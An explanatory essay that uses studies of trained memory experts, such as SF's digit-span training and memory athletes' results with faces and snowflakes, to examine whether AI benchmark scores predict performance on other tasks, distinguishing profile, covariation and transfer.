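# Memory experts and AI benchmarks: does skill in one domain predict performance in others?

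## What does it mean for a skill or a test score to generalise?

A skill generalises when it helps with tasks other than those used to learn it. A test score generalises when it supports correct conclusions about tasks that were not on the test. Psychologists have studied how far skills generalise in people who practise one thing intensively. The same question now matters to anyone who builds, buys or regulates artificial intelligence, because companies introduce new models largely by their test scores, and customers want the models for other work.

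In the late 1970s, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University spent about two years practising repeating random digits in the order he heard them. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reported that he went from 7 digits to about 80, but could repeat only about six consonants when tested three months into the training. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new AI model, reports a score of 98% on a mathematics test, FrontierMath Tier 4. Someone who meets the student might expect him to be good with names, and someone who reads the announcement might expect the model to give good legal advice. Both would be using performance on one task to predict performance on another.

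Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each such move needs its own justification. The student heard new random strings at every session, so his skill certainly extended to strings he had never practised. But "good memory" and "good memory for digits" fit all his digit trials equally well, and only a test on other material, such as consonants, can distinguish them. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and applies it to AI. A model that passes a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text attached, and testing it on more questions of the same type will not show which.

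### The basic terms

A memory expert, also called a mnemonist, memorist or memory athlete, is a person with an exceptional trained memory for some kind of material. The usual measure is digit span, the longest string of random digits that a person can repeat in order after seeing or hearing it once. Joseph Jacobs devised it in 1887, and *Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity* calls it perhaps the most common component of intelligence tests.

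In Chase and Ericsson's version, the experimenter read out one digit per second. The next string was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake, so the length stayed near the person's limit. They defined the span as the length that a person gets right half the time, which is about seven digits for most adults. Ericsson later explained in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that one digit per second leaves an ordinary person no time to move the digits into long-term memory, so the test measures only what short-term memory can hold.

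In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One example is FrontierMath, which Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes as containing mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. A capability evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do, including benchmarks and trials that experts run by hand. OpenAI used both to examine GPT-6 Astra's skill at attacking computer systems. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tested whether the model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Separately, experts found that the model, with its usual safeguards off, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened web browsers.

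The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice.

Developers first pretrain these models for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Developers then adapt the base model to chosen tasks or behaviour, which is called post-training. They may train it on further examples from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers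 use reinforcement learning with checkable answers to improve models at mathematics and at writing code.

The student's training was much simpler to describe than a base model's. He practised digits for about an hour a day, and the experimenters knew exactly what he had practised. A base model has been trained on some mathematics, law and almost everything else before anyone trains it for a particular test.

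### Profile, covariation and transfer

"Performance in one domain predicts performance in another" can mean at least three different things, and people often slide between them.

The claim that a skill or test score generalises may be a claim about a *profile*, meaning that a particular person or model is good at one thing and also good at another. A profile claim does not explain how the individual came to be that way, but it does need a standard for "good". Memory experiments have an advantage here because they can count both digits and consonants as items, and Chase and Ericsson note that the normal span stays near seven over many types of material. A span of eighty digits can therefore be meaningfully compared with a span of six consonants. Two benchmark percentages have no such common unit. As Reynolds points out, putting a legal score and a quantitative score on the same scale from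 zero to one does not make a gain of 0.05 the same amount of improvement in both. To call a model "equally good" at law and mathematics, someone has to choose an outside standard, such as the performance of other models or of human professionals.

*Covariation* means that, across a group of people or models, those that do better at one thing tend to do better at another. It allows for exceptions, and it can hold in one group but not in another. It is easy to assume when two tests have similar names. *Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity* compared people's digit spans with their results on other memory tasks and found no significant relation to the short-term or long-term ones. People with longer spans were, however, better at remembering when events had occurred. On this evidence, digit span reflects memory for the order of events more than memory capacity,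 though nearly everyone would assume from the name "memory span" that it measures capacity.

*Transfer* means that training on one task causes better performance on another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the tasks are similar, such as memorising digits and memorising consonants, and far transfer when they are not, such as memorising digits and doing mathematics. In both cases, better performance means scoring higher than the same person or model would have without the training.

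One statement can combine all three claims. Writing about an earlier model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI attributed improvements on FrontierMath and similar tests to "stronger general reasoning and abstraction" rather than a narrow skill, and said these abilities "carry directly" into scientific work such as coding, data analysis and experimental design. This could be a claim about a profile, that a model strong at FrontierMath is also strong at coding. The word "improvements" suggests covariation, with mathematics scores and other abilities rising together from model to model. "Carry directly" sounds like transfer. All three claims may be true, but a FrontierMath score alone does not establish any of them. The profile claim needs a coding test for that model, the covariation claim needs scores for many models, and the transfer claim needs some way to find out what the mathematics training did.

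### Covariation without transfer

As an invented example, suppose four developers each train one model. Without special training, every model would score 20 on both tests. Each unit of training in a subject adds 10 points to the test in that subject and nothing to the other test.

| Model | Units of mathematics training | Units of law training | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
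| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 4 | 70 | 60 |
| Model 4 | 7 | 6 | 90 | 80 |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, and the ordinary correlation between the scores is about 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The scores covary strongly, but there is no transfer, because the example assumes there is none. They rise together only because developers who spent more on mathematics also spent more on law.

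If Model 2 gets four more units of mathematics training and nothing else changes, its mathematics score rises from 50 to 90 and its law score stays at 50. Someone who had seen only the two score columns would have expected a law score near 80, based on Model 4, which also has 90 in mathematics.

The correlation is still useful for prediction. If a fifth developer divides its effort in the same way as the other four and its model scores 70 in mathematics, 60 is a sensible guess for its law score. That guess fails for a company that trains only for mathematics.

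*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, describes the same problem using two possible worlds ("Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models). In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers do unrelated work to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. The essay concludes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. The table is an example of a contingent world with four members.

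Transfer can also be real when the correlation between scores is weak or negative. Suppose each unit of mathematics training adds 2 points to the law score as well, and every developer has exactly 8 units to divide between the subjects. Moving one unit from law to mathematics raises a model's mathematics score by 10 points. It lowers the law score by 8, because the model loses 10 points from law training and gains 2 from mathematics training. Across these developers, models that are better at mathematics are worse at law, even though mathematics training improves law scores.

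### Which evidence bears on which claim

Studies of memory experts can show a person's profile across tasks and, with the right design, can test for transfer. Traditionally, researchers brought a recognised expert into the laboratory and tested them on a range of tasks, which gives a profile. Chase and Ericsson saw a difficulty in going further, because nobody knows how much an existing expert's initial abilities contributed. If a memory champion was also excellent with consonants, the training might have caused it, or the champion might always have been like that and taken up memory contests for that reason. An ordinary score on consonants is more informative, because it counts against transfer unless the champion began below average.

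Chase and Ericsson avoided the difficulty by starting with a student of average memory and following the skill from the start, so their experiment is evidence about transfer as well as profile. It is not evidence about covariation, because one person provides only one pair of scores and a correlation requires many.

Benchmark correlations measure whether models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another. To compute them, Epoch AI takes a pair of benchmarks, ranks the models that have scores on both, and measures how well the rankings agree. Epoch AI doesn't change the models to see how their scores respond, so the result can't distinguish the effect of a shared ability from that of a shared training budget. Any particular model may also be an exception to the overall pattern. The correlations can support a forecast for a new model if its developers work much as earlier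 ones did.

Only an intervention tests transfer directly. A researcher can train one copy of a base model on mathematics, leave another copy unchanged, and give both a law test for which neither received extra training. Any reliable difference in the law scores is the effect of the mathematics training. In the invented example, the difference would be zero, despite the correlation of 0.98.

Even so, the experiment measures only the effect of additional mathematics on a model already pretrained on a great deal of law, not on one trained without any legal text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers disclose little about their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell how much law it included. A law test that seems remote from mathematics to the experimenter may therefore closely resemble text the model was already trained on.

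## How narrow is a memory expert's advantage?

SF was the student in Chase and Ericsson's study who learned to repeat 80 digits. For his first four sessions, he repeated the digits to himself until it was time to recall them, as most people do. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span rose sharply, and for the first time he reported using a memory aid, thinking of groups of digits as running times.

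After that he improved steadily. His span averaged about 21 digits in the week before session 62, about 32 in the week before session 99, and more than 80 at the end, after over 250 hours in the laboratory. Another volunteer did about as well as SF for the first four days but never found a memory aid. He hardly improved and quit after a couple of weeks.

SF took the consonant test after three months of practice. Chase and Ericsson count 100 sessions as six months, so this was around session 50, when his digit span was somewhere between 15 and 21. Practice had by then at least doubled his digit span, with "no transfer at all" to consonants. His consonant span was six, or about seven by a figure they give elsewhere, and both are normal. The often-quoted contrast between 80 digits and six consonants compares a late score with an early one. Some benefit might have appeared later, though Chase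 and Ericsson give reasons to doubt it. Even after 250 hours, SF never grouped more than five digits into a single meaningful unit or held more than six in mind by repeating them. His basic short-term capacity seems not to have changed.

His results do not depend on a rare gift. According to *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory*, the original research included a second student with a normal digit span, who also passed 80 digits after several hundred hours of practice. In *Mnemonic Training for the Acquisition of Skilled Digit Memory*, Kliegl, Smith and colleagues (1987) taught two more people with average spans to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits.

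SF's skill may, however, have been unusually narrow for a memory expert. Chase and Ericsson compared him with two of the best-known experts, S and VP, at memorising a grid of 50 digits. After about six months of practice he was at least as fast as they had been, and after a year and a half he was much better. But Chase and Ericsson note that SF's skill, unlike that of S and VP, was limited to digits. He had practised nothing else, whereas people who enter memory contests also practise memorising many other kinds of material.

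### Numbers, faces and snowflakes

Maguire, Valentine and colleagues (2002), in *Routes to remembering*, tested ten male memory experts. Eight had placed at the highest levels of the World Memory Championships, and the other two were known from earlier research. The ten had practised memory techniques for an average of eleven years. The controls were ten men of similar age and handedness who reported no exceptional memory.

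Each man lay in a brain scanner and saw items one at a time, for four seconds each. The items were three-digit numbers, photographs of faces, or pictures of snowflakes, with five sequences of six items for each material. After every sequence he saw pairs of items from it and chose the one that had come earlier. After the scan he took a recognition test, in which each pair held one item that he had seen and one that he had not, and he had to pick out the old one. The men also took standard tests of reasoning and memory. These are the average scores:

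| Test | Memory experts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising three-digit numbers (out of 30) | 25.9 | 18.5 |
| Recognising faces (out of 30) | 27.6 | 25.7 |
| Recognising snowflakes (out of 30) | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Reasoning with visual patterns (scaled score) | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Redrawing a complex figure after 30 minutes (out of 36) | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| Retelling a story at once (out of 56) | 50.5 | 43.5 |
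| Retelling a story after 30 minutes (out of 56) | 48.5 | 42.9 |

The recognition scores understate the experts' lead on numbers, because someone who guessed every time would still get about 15 out of 30. If a person recognises some items and guesses the rest, getting half of the guesses right, the number recognised is twice the score minus 30. On that assumption, the experts recognised about 22 of the 30 numbers and the controls about 7. For faces the figures are about 25 and 21, and for snowflakes about 9 in both groups. The men also said after each choice whether they were confident in it. Counting only correct choices made with confidence gives similar results: 23 for the experts against 8 for the controls on numbers, 22 against 20 on faces, and 9 against 7 on snowflakes.

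The two groups had the same average score on snowflakes, but groups of ten are too small to prove that the experts had no advantage there. Given how much scores varied within each group, the true difference could plausibly be about three items in either direction. That range excludes anything like the seven-item lead on numbers, but not a modest general benefit. There is a faint hint of such a benefit in the test of order, where the experts led by 1.6 points out of 15 on numbers, 1.0 on faces and 1.3 on snowflakes. Unlike their lead on recognition, this small lead did not disappear for snowflakes, though none of these differences in order scores was reliable.

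Maguire and colleagues chose snowflakes, which are unusual and hard to put into words, because they expected memory experts to have little or no advantage on them. They wanted to compare brain activity with and without a gap in performance, so they also picked one material on which they expected a large gap and one on which they expected a smaller gap. The snowflake result confirmed their prediction. But the researchers did not draw snowflakes at random from all the things a person might try to remember, so the result can't show how often an expert's advantage will vanish on new material.

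Memory experts' advantage can extend beyond strings of random digits to stories. The experts retold a story better than the controls, although they were not more intelligent (estimated verbal IQs averaged 111 and 112). Maguire and colleagues point out that the verbal tests resemble the tasks in memory competitions, whereas the experts do not generally practise recalling visual patterns, such as the complex figure.

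Memory contests cover a fair range of material. *Memory Athletes and Researchers Collaborate to Dissect Feats of Memory*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the 2015 Extreme Memory Tournament, where contestants had one minute to memorise 80 digits, 50 words, a shuffled pack of cards, 30 pictures in order, or 30 faces with names. One contestant, Simon Reinhard, set that year's records for cards, names and words. His advantage extends roughly to the kinds of material he has practised, and SF's was narrow because he practised a narrow range.

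### Memorising pi

Not everyone accepts that practice sets the limits. The longest dispute concerns Rajan Mahadevan, who held the world record in 1981 with 31,811 digits of pi, according to *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist*. *Rajan* (Thompson, Frieman and colleagues, 1991) reports tests of his digit span and his memory for grids of numbers. He used a retrieval structure (a prepared set of cues for recalling items in order) and needed less study time as he practised, both of which fitted Chase and Ericsson's account of skilled memory, but Thompson's group argued that he did not fit it in other ways. In 1993, Thompson, Cowan and Frieman went further and proposed that he had been born with a superior memory capacity for digits and letters.

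If the 1991 paper was right, training alone could not explain exceptional memory, because at least one expert, Mahadevan, owed his advantage to a basic capacity that he had not acquired by practising. In *Uncovering the structure of a memorist's superior "basic" memory capacity*, Ericsson, Delaney and colleagues (2004) replicated the key observations, so the two sides agree about what Mahadevan could do. After running new experiments, they concluded that his memory for digits depended on encoding techniques he had learned while memorising pi, which took him nearly a thousand hours, about four times as long as SF spent in the laboratory. Mahadevan is a co-author of both the 1991 paper and the 2004 reply.

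The reply shows that his digit memory can be explained without innate capacity. But the experiments came long after he had learned pi, so they can't rule out that he also began with a better memory than most people. Chase and Ericsson avoided this problem by starting with a beginner.

Chao Lu recited 67,890 decimals of pi, more than twice Mahadevan's record, after thousands of hours of memorisation. Yet Hu, Ericsson and colleagues (2009), in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, found that his digit span was normal. Most other memory experts studied have spans of more than 15 digits.

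Chao Lu had memorised one very long number, but he was also much better than ordinary people at memorising other digits when he could study them at his own pace. He had no advantage when digits arrived quickly and he heard or saw them only once. Hu and Ericsson conclude in *Memorization and recall of very long lists* that memorising very long lists and memorising rapidly presented ones depend on different mechanisms.

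So whether SF or Chao Lu had the better memory for digits depends on how much time they had to learn them. SF did better when the digits came at one per second, and Chao Lu has the more impressive record for digits learned without time pressure. Anyone who knew only about the pi record would have expected Chao Lu to have an enormous digit span, but he didn't, even though both tasks use the same ten symbols.

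### Are memory experts bad with faces?

Popular accounts sometimes say that memory experts may have impaired memory for faces. A Cambridge University Press blog post, "superior memory does not come without a cost" (2017), makes a similar claim. Its evidence about memory for faces and pictures comes from one man, whom Raz and colleagues studied in 2009 under the name PI. He could recite more than 65,000 decimals of pi. His working memory was at the 99.9th percentile and his general memory was average, but he scored at the 3rd percentile or below on tests of visual memory, which used faces with neutral expressions and pictures of common events.

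A score at the 3rd percentile is very low, but about 3% of people score that low without having memorised pi. Nobody knows how PI would have scored before he started. The researchers speculated that he had become worse with neutral faces because he trained himself on highly emotional images. Calling this weakness a "cost" assumes that the training caused it, which a single test of one person cannot show.

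The ten experts in the snowflake experiment were, if anything, slightly better with faces than their controls. The most detailed evidence comes from *Super-Memorizers Are Not Super-Recognizers* (Ramon, Miellet and colleagues, 2016), a study of two leading memory competitors. Both men had repeatedly won the names-and-faces event at the World Memory Championships and held world records in it. If years of training with faces can improve face recognition, these two should show it.

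One task imitated the contest. Participants studied 96 photographs of faces, each with a first name and a surname, for as long as they liked, and then wrote down the names they could remember. In a harder version, they saw 50 faces one at a time, only once, with the hair and other surroundings cropped out. They did this separately with white European and East Asian faces. Other tasks involved no names. In one, participants had to say which faces they had seen earlier in a different photograph. In another, the Cambridge Face Memory Test, they studied six unfamiliar faces and then had to pick them out under increasingly difficult conditions. Researchers use this test to find "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces.

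| Task | Champion 1 | Champion 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names for 96 faces (out of 96) | 92 | 96 | 37.5 (control average) |
| Names for 50 European faces (out of 50) | 22.5 | 30 | 6.9 (control average) |
| Names for 50 East Asian faces (out of 50) | 13.5 | 19.5 | 3.7 (control average) |
| Telling old European faces from new (d′) | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.56 (control average) |
| Telling old East Asian faces from new (d′) | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.00 (control average) |
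| Cambridge Face Memory Test (out of 102) | 62 | 67 | 90 (super-recogniser threshold) |

(The measure d′ is zero for someone who can't tell old faces from new ones, and rises as they get better at it.)

The two champions were far ahead of the controls when there were names to learn, but ordinary when there were none. Most people recognise faces of their own race more easily than others, and the champions, who are both German, showed this other-race effect to about the same degree as the controls. People also find upside-down faces harder to match. When everyone attended to the eyes, turning the faces upside down lowered the controls' accuracy by about eight percentage points and the two champions' by about nine and eight. When everyone attended to the lower part of the face, it lowered the champions' accuracy less than the controls', but the difference was not significant.

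The two champions said that in the contest-style task they treated each face as a token and used other details in the photograph to build an association with the name. Ramon and colleagues add that neither man is among the top scorers at memorising pictures without faces. Both are extremely good at attaching names to faces, but about average at knowing whether they have seen a face before.

Training may not fully explain even the champions' advantage with names. The first champion credits his results entirely to technique and practice, but the second says he always had a very good memory for names and faces, before he learned any techniques. Ramon and colleagues also mention an untrained person in earlier research who learned names for faces better than the trained experts did. The controls' scores in their own experiment varied widely, and some controls who took longer over the photographs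 scored quite well.

### Is there also a wider gift for attention?

Sigala (2015), in *Effects of memory training or task design?*, writes that the exceptional abilities of people who excel with numbers do not generalise to other cognitive domains. The results that fit this claim least well come from Henry Roediger, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis. He and his colleagues brought seven world-class memory athletes into the laboratory and compared them with 15 college students. *Extreme Memory*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on his 2014 conference talk about the athletes.

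The athletes were predictably better at remembering words. After seeing 100 words at two-second intervals, they recalled about 70 and the students about 10. On a surprise test the next day, the athletes still recalled about 50 and the students one or two. Roediger was more impressed by the athletes' results on computation span, a task in which participants see an equation such as 5 + 4 = 9, say whether it is true, and remember the middle digit while going on to the next equation. Psychologists think such tasks measure control of attention as much as memory. Out of seven trials at a fast rate, the athletes got six or seven right and the students only two.

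The athletes also did very well on the Stroop task, which involves no memorising. A person sees the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in green ink, and has to name the ink colour while ignoring the word. Roediger concluded that a hallmark of memory athletes, besides a great memory, is "being able to control your attention really well".

If that is right, the experts have a wider advantage than the snowflakes suggest. But the two tasks need different explanations.

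Computation span still requires people to remember digits, which is what memory athletes practise most. Someone who can store a digit quickly and reliably has more time for the sums. SF was a student of average memory who had trained only on digits. At session 99, a second experimenter read him a random letter after each group of digits, and he had to repeat the letter aloud at once. His span fell from about 32 digits to about 20, which is still nearly three times what most people can manage without distraction. An excellent score on computation span could therefore come from digit practice alone. A better test of attention would replace the digits with snowflakes or nonsense shapes. If the athletes still led by a wide margin, practised technique would be a poor explanation.

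Techniques for storing digits don't help anyone name the colour of ink, so the Stroop result must have another source. One possibility is that people who already concentrate well are more likely to take up memory contests and succeed in them. Memory athletes seem to be unusual in other ways too. In *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance*, researchers studied 23 athletes from the world's top fifty and had to turn to gifted students and members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, to find equally intelligent controls. The published account of Roediger's talk does not mention matching the students to the athletes, so some of the difference on the Stroop task may reflect general ability or motivation.

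Memory athletes may have had average memories before they trained and still have been exceptional in other ways, such as concentration. Nelson Dellis, one of Roediger's seven, has said that he started without the skill, read a book and practised a lot. *Brain organization of a memory champion*, by Chauvin, Zheng and colleagues, confirms that he did not have a great memory when young. He won the US championship within two years of starting to train, and went from memorising 178 digits in five minutes at 27 to 339 by 30. This is good evidence that practice made him better with digits, but it doesn't rule out that he already had exceptional concentration.

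The alternative is that memory training improves attention generally, but a large improvement is hard to reconcile with the experts' scores on other tasks. Hours of forming vivid images under time pressure might well teach a person to ignore distractions in any task. That should help someone study a snowflake for four seconds before an expected test, which surely rewards concentration. The ten experts did no better than their controls on that test or at redrawing a complex figure, although groups of ten can't exclude a small improvement.

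Selection seems the more likely explanation of the Stroop result, but the evidence for either view is thin. Roediger told WGLT (2017) that there are very few studies of people who compete in memory contests, and his own comparison rests on seven competitors. Washington University in St. Louis described the research as "in its early stages" and the findings on attention as preliminary. It would be most useful to give beginners a Stroop test before they learn any memory techniques and another after a few hundred hours of practice. Chase and Ericsson's design allows this, unlike a study of people who are already champions.

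## Why does a trained memory for digits stay with digits?

After SF recalled a string, Chase and Ericsson asked him what he had been thinking while he listened. From his answers they developed skilled memory theory, which explains exceptional memory by three things a person can acquire. The first is an encoding system, a set of rules for turning meaningless items into meaningful ones. The second is a retrieval structure like Mahadevan's, which the person uses to find the items in long-term memory. The third is speed, which comes with practice.

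### How SF remembered 3492

SF was a long-distance runner who ran 10 to 13 miles a day and knew good times from bad at distances from the half-mile to the marathon. When he heard 3, 4, 9 and 2, he thought of a mile run in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record.

Chase and Ericsson model SF's coding of digits as a series of choices that starts before the number is complete. With 3492, the first two digits could begin a time for three-quarters of a mile, a mile or 10,000 metres. The 9 narrows this to a near-record mile, and SF adds the 2 as tenths of a second. If 3493 appears later, it fits the same narrow category, so he notes that it is a tenth of a second slower.

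SF remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6 years, because 8 minutes 96 seconds isn't a valid running time. He remembered 1943 as near the end of the Second World War. After 100 sessions, he was coding about 65% of digit groups as running times, 25% as ages and 5% as years or number patterns.

SF also had to remember where 3492 belonged. He decided how to divide a string before he heard the first digit. For 80 digits, the best reconstruction of his plan is 444 444 – 333 333 – 444 – 333 – 444 – 5, where each figure is the number of digits in a group. If 3492 arrived as the 17th to 20th digits, it would be the fifth group, in the middle of the second set of three, and SF would link the near-record mile to that position.

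He coded each group this way while listening to later digits. When the experimenters interrupted him partway through a string, his coding was about four to seven seconds behind the digits he was hearing. He had little more in mind than the last one to three digits he had heard and the group he was still coding.

After the final digit, SF spent between half a minute and two minutes going over the sets from last to first. Then he recalled the string from the beginning. When he reached the middle of the second set, he remembered that the group there was a near-record mile time, and from that he recalled 3492. He said the digits within a group at about three per second and paused for about two seconds before the next group.

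Tests with 30-digit strings support this account. The experimenters gave SF one group and asked for the group before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds on average when both groups were in the same set and 10.1 seconds when they were in different sets. If he had simply learned each group as the cue for the next one, the boundary between sets should not have mattered.

SF used the same positions for every string, so each position should have brought back several old groups as well as the new one. He did sometimes recall a group from the same position in the previous string, and Chase and Ericsson could only speculate about how he usually avoided this mistake. Delaney (2018) says the experts combine position with meaningful associations and with cues about how recent a group was.

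A running time is also a less exact cue than the example suggests. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, reports an experiment with five elite and four recreational runners. They saw 40 random four-digit numbers, had ten seconds to describe each as a running time, and then tried to work out the numbers from their descriptions. The elite runners did better on the first two digits, but neither group did reliably better than guessing on the last two.

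SF must therefore have stored more than the kind of race and the quality of the time. A runner known as NB, who later trained to a span of about 21 digits, reported codes that SF may also have used. She noticed repeated digits, as in 2942, and neighbouring ones, as in 2398, and she compared one group with the next. These codes are as specific to numbers as the running times are.

### Strings with and without running times

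SF's reports could have been wrong, since people don't always know why they succeed at something. Chase and Ericsson tested his reports by controlling which digits he heard. In session 42, before he had begun to use ages, they gave him strings that contained no running times when divided in his usual way, and no easy patterns such as ascending or repeated digits. In session 47, they gave him strings made up entirely of running times.

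| Test | Average of the four days before | Test day |
|---|---|---|
| **No running times:** digit span | 15.9 | 12.7 |
| Groups coded as running times | 68% | 41% |
| Digits recalled after the session | 124 | 79 |
| **All running times:** digit span | 15.3 | 19.5 |
| Groups coded as running times | 87% | 100% |
| Digits recalled after the session | 155 | 192 |

The fall from 15.9 to 12.7 understates how much SF depended on running times, because he adapted during the session. At that stage of the study, each session began with a string of five digits, which grew by one digit at a time until he made a mistake. On the day without running times, he made this first mistake at almost the same length as when he was a beginner.

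He then found ways around the problem. He turned 564, which isn't a time, into 6:04 and remembered that he had converted it. About halfway through the session, he also began to divide 13 digits as 1-3-3-3-3 instead of the 3-3-3-4 the experimenters had expected, which gave him some running times they had not planned. The 41% in the table comes from tricks like these. Converting numbers became a small but permanent part of his system. A person can therefore extend an encoding system to handle awkward material, though here that material was still digits.

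The researchers also wrote SF's rules as a computer program, which correctly predicted how he would code a string 85% to 95% of the time. When they gave him the same digits again after a month, he used the same code for 38 of 47 groups, and only two of the nine differences had no obvious explanation. The program is good evidence about how SF interpreted digits, but it did not simulate how he recalled them. A later computer model, EPAM IV, does include a learned retrieval structure. Richman (1995) describes it as an extension of a general theory of perception and memory from 1959.

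The best evidence that codes alone are not enough comes from another volunteer, who practised for about a hundred hours and invented her own system of dates and times of day. She remembered 9365342, for example, as 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She progressed much as SF had until she reached about 18 digits, where she stayed for several weeks before giving up.

Chase and Ericsson judged her codes to be as good as SF's. But she grouped the digits in whatever way occurred to her as she listened, so she had no prepared positions to attach the groups to. She had to keep their order in short-term memory, which could hold only about four groups. The researchers taught SF's whole system to another long-distance runner, who after 75 hours was slightly ahead of where SF had been at that point. With one person in each condition, the difference might have other causes, such as motivation, but the theory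 does predict a plateau at about four groups.

### Did his short-term memory grow?

SF could repeat 80 digits, but his habits suggest that his short-term memory was no bigger than that of someone who can repeat seven. He kept his groups of digits small and never put more than four groups into a set, because he found that he lost track of the order with five. Other experts with very different codes seem to have kept to similar limits. Rückle, a mathematics professor whose memory psychologists studied in the early twentieth century, coded digits six at a time, but as two related groups of three.

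The amount of information in each unit changed. *Representational recoding and capacity limits*, a 2026 paper, gives the formula C ∝ K × I, where C is a person's effective capacity, K is the number of units the person can keep active at once, and I is the average information in each unit. If K stays at four and each unit grows from one digit to four, capacity rises from 4 digits to 16.

Sixteen is still far short of 80, so the rest has to come from long-term memory. In one experiment, SF recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a string and recalling it, which should have cleared his short-term memory. His span fell only from 20.6 to 16.3, and almost all of the loss was in the last group of digits, which he was still repeating to himself. Copying shapes for 20 seconds had no effect. By the end of the study, he could also recall more than 90% of the digits from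 an entire session, which Ericsson puts at 200 to 300.

These results show that SF did not need a larger short-term memory. They can't completely rule out a small increase, because groups of three and four may have been a habit that he had no reason to change. His normal span for consonants is the most direct evidence against an increase, but that test was early in his training.

SF kept improving because he got faster. His coding rules and retrieval structure were essentially complete after 100 hours of practice, but his span kept rising through 250 hours. When he controlled the pace himself, his pauses between groups became much shorter over the two years. Shorter pauses gave him time to store more groups when the digits came at one per second.

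They also limited his skill with digits. For more than a year and a half, he couldn't code digits when the experimenters read three per second, and his span dropped to eight or nine. Eventually, at about five digits per second, he could code one or two groups and repeat a few more digits to himself, for a total of about 11.

Later experts have recalled many more digits at the standard speed. In *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist*, Ericsson, Cheng and colleagues studied a man with a span of 200 digits. They attribute his advantage to well-known memory techniques and to training that concentrated on speed.

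### Places, people and objects

Most modern memory athletes use a different retrieval structure from SF's. In the method of loci, also called a memory palace, they learn a fixed route through familiar places, such as the rooms of a house. To memorise a list, they imagine each item doing something at the next place on the route. To recall it, they follow the route again in their mind and see what is there. They can also follow it backwards, or go straight to the tenth place to find the tenth item.

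The items have to be easy to picture, which digits and playing cards are not. Many memory athletes therefore learn a *person-action-object system*, which gives every card or number its own person, action and object. Chauvin and colleagues describe the one Nelson Dellis uses for cards. His person for the ace of spades is Arnold Schwarzenegger, his action for the ace of hearts is screaming at something, and his object for the two of diamonds is a basketball. If the cards come in that order, Dellis pictures Schwarzenegger screaming at a basketball in, say, his bedroom. One place now holds three cards in order, because the person always comes first and the object last.

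An athlete gives every two-digit number its own person, action and object. To remember 578423, the athlete combines the person for 57, the action for 84 and the object for 23 into one scene. Oxford University Press's *Exceptional Memory, Mnemonics, and Expertise* notes that current athletes rarely use an older system, which turns digits into sounds, sounds into words and words into images, because the translation is difficult and slow. With six digits in every scene, Dellis's 339 digits would fit into 57 places.

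A route can hold anything the person can picture, such as a shopping list or a series of historical events, but the list of images for 00 to 99 is useful only for numbers. SF's retrieval structure may have been less flexible than a route, since Chase and Ericsson observed that it seemed to work well only with the kinds of code he had practised. He could rearrange it, though, and his performance did not suffer when they told him to put all the digits into groups of three, or all into groups of four.

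### Teaching the skill to two students

SF invented his own system, so nobody controlled what he learned or when. Kliegl and colleagues controlled the training of their two students. They gave the students a sightseeing tour of West Berlin and had them memorise a series of landmarks in order. Each student then learned a ready-made code for digits.

One student, known as SP, learned the dates of 100 historical events. He put a 1 in front of each group of three digits, so 492 became Columbus's voyage in 1492 and 789 became the French Revolution. He then imagined each event at the next landmark. The first time he tried the complete method, at his own pace, he recalled 72 of 75 digits.

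SP later twice recalled 90 digits presented at one per second. This was much easier than SF's feat in one respect, because the experimenters built the strings from only 25 groups of three digits. SP knew dates for all 25 groups and had prepared a simple image for each. On a standard digit span test with random digits, he improved only from 7 to 10 over the whole training.

SP was brilliant with some strings of digits and close to ordinary with others because he had learned dates for 100 of the 1,000 possible three-digit groups, from 000 to 999. In a random string, only about one group in ten would match an event.

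His errors show the same dependence on dates. He made 292 mistakes in 1,680 groups, mostly by forgetting a group or putting it in the wrong place. When he recalled a wrong group, it was nearly always another date from the set in use. Only two wrong answers were not dates he had learned, and both look like typing errors.

The landmarks, in contrast, worked for words as well. Before training, SP could put only two or three words from a list of 30 in their correct positions. Afterwards he placed all 30 correctly at four seconds per word and 25 at two seconds. The same 30 landmarks served for both words and dates, but he had practised the method on word lists, so this isn't transfer to unfamiliar material.

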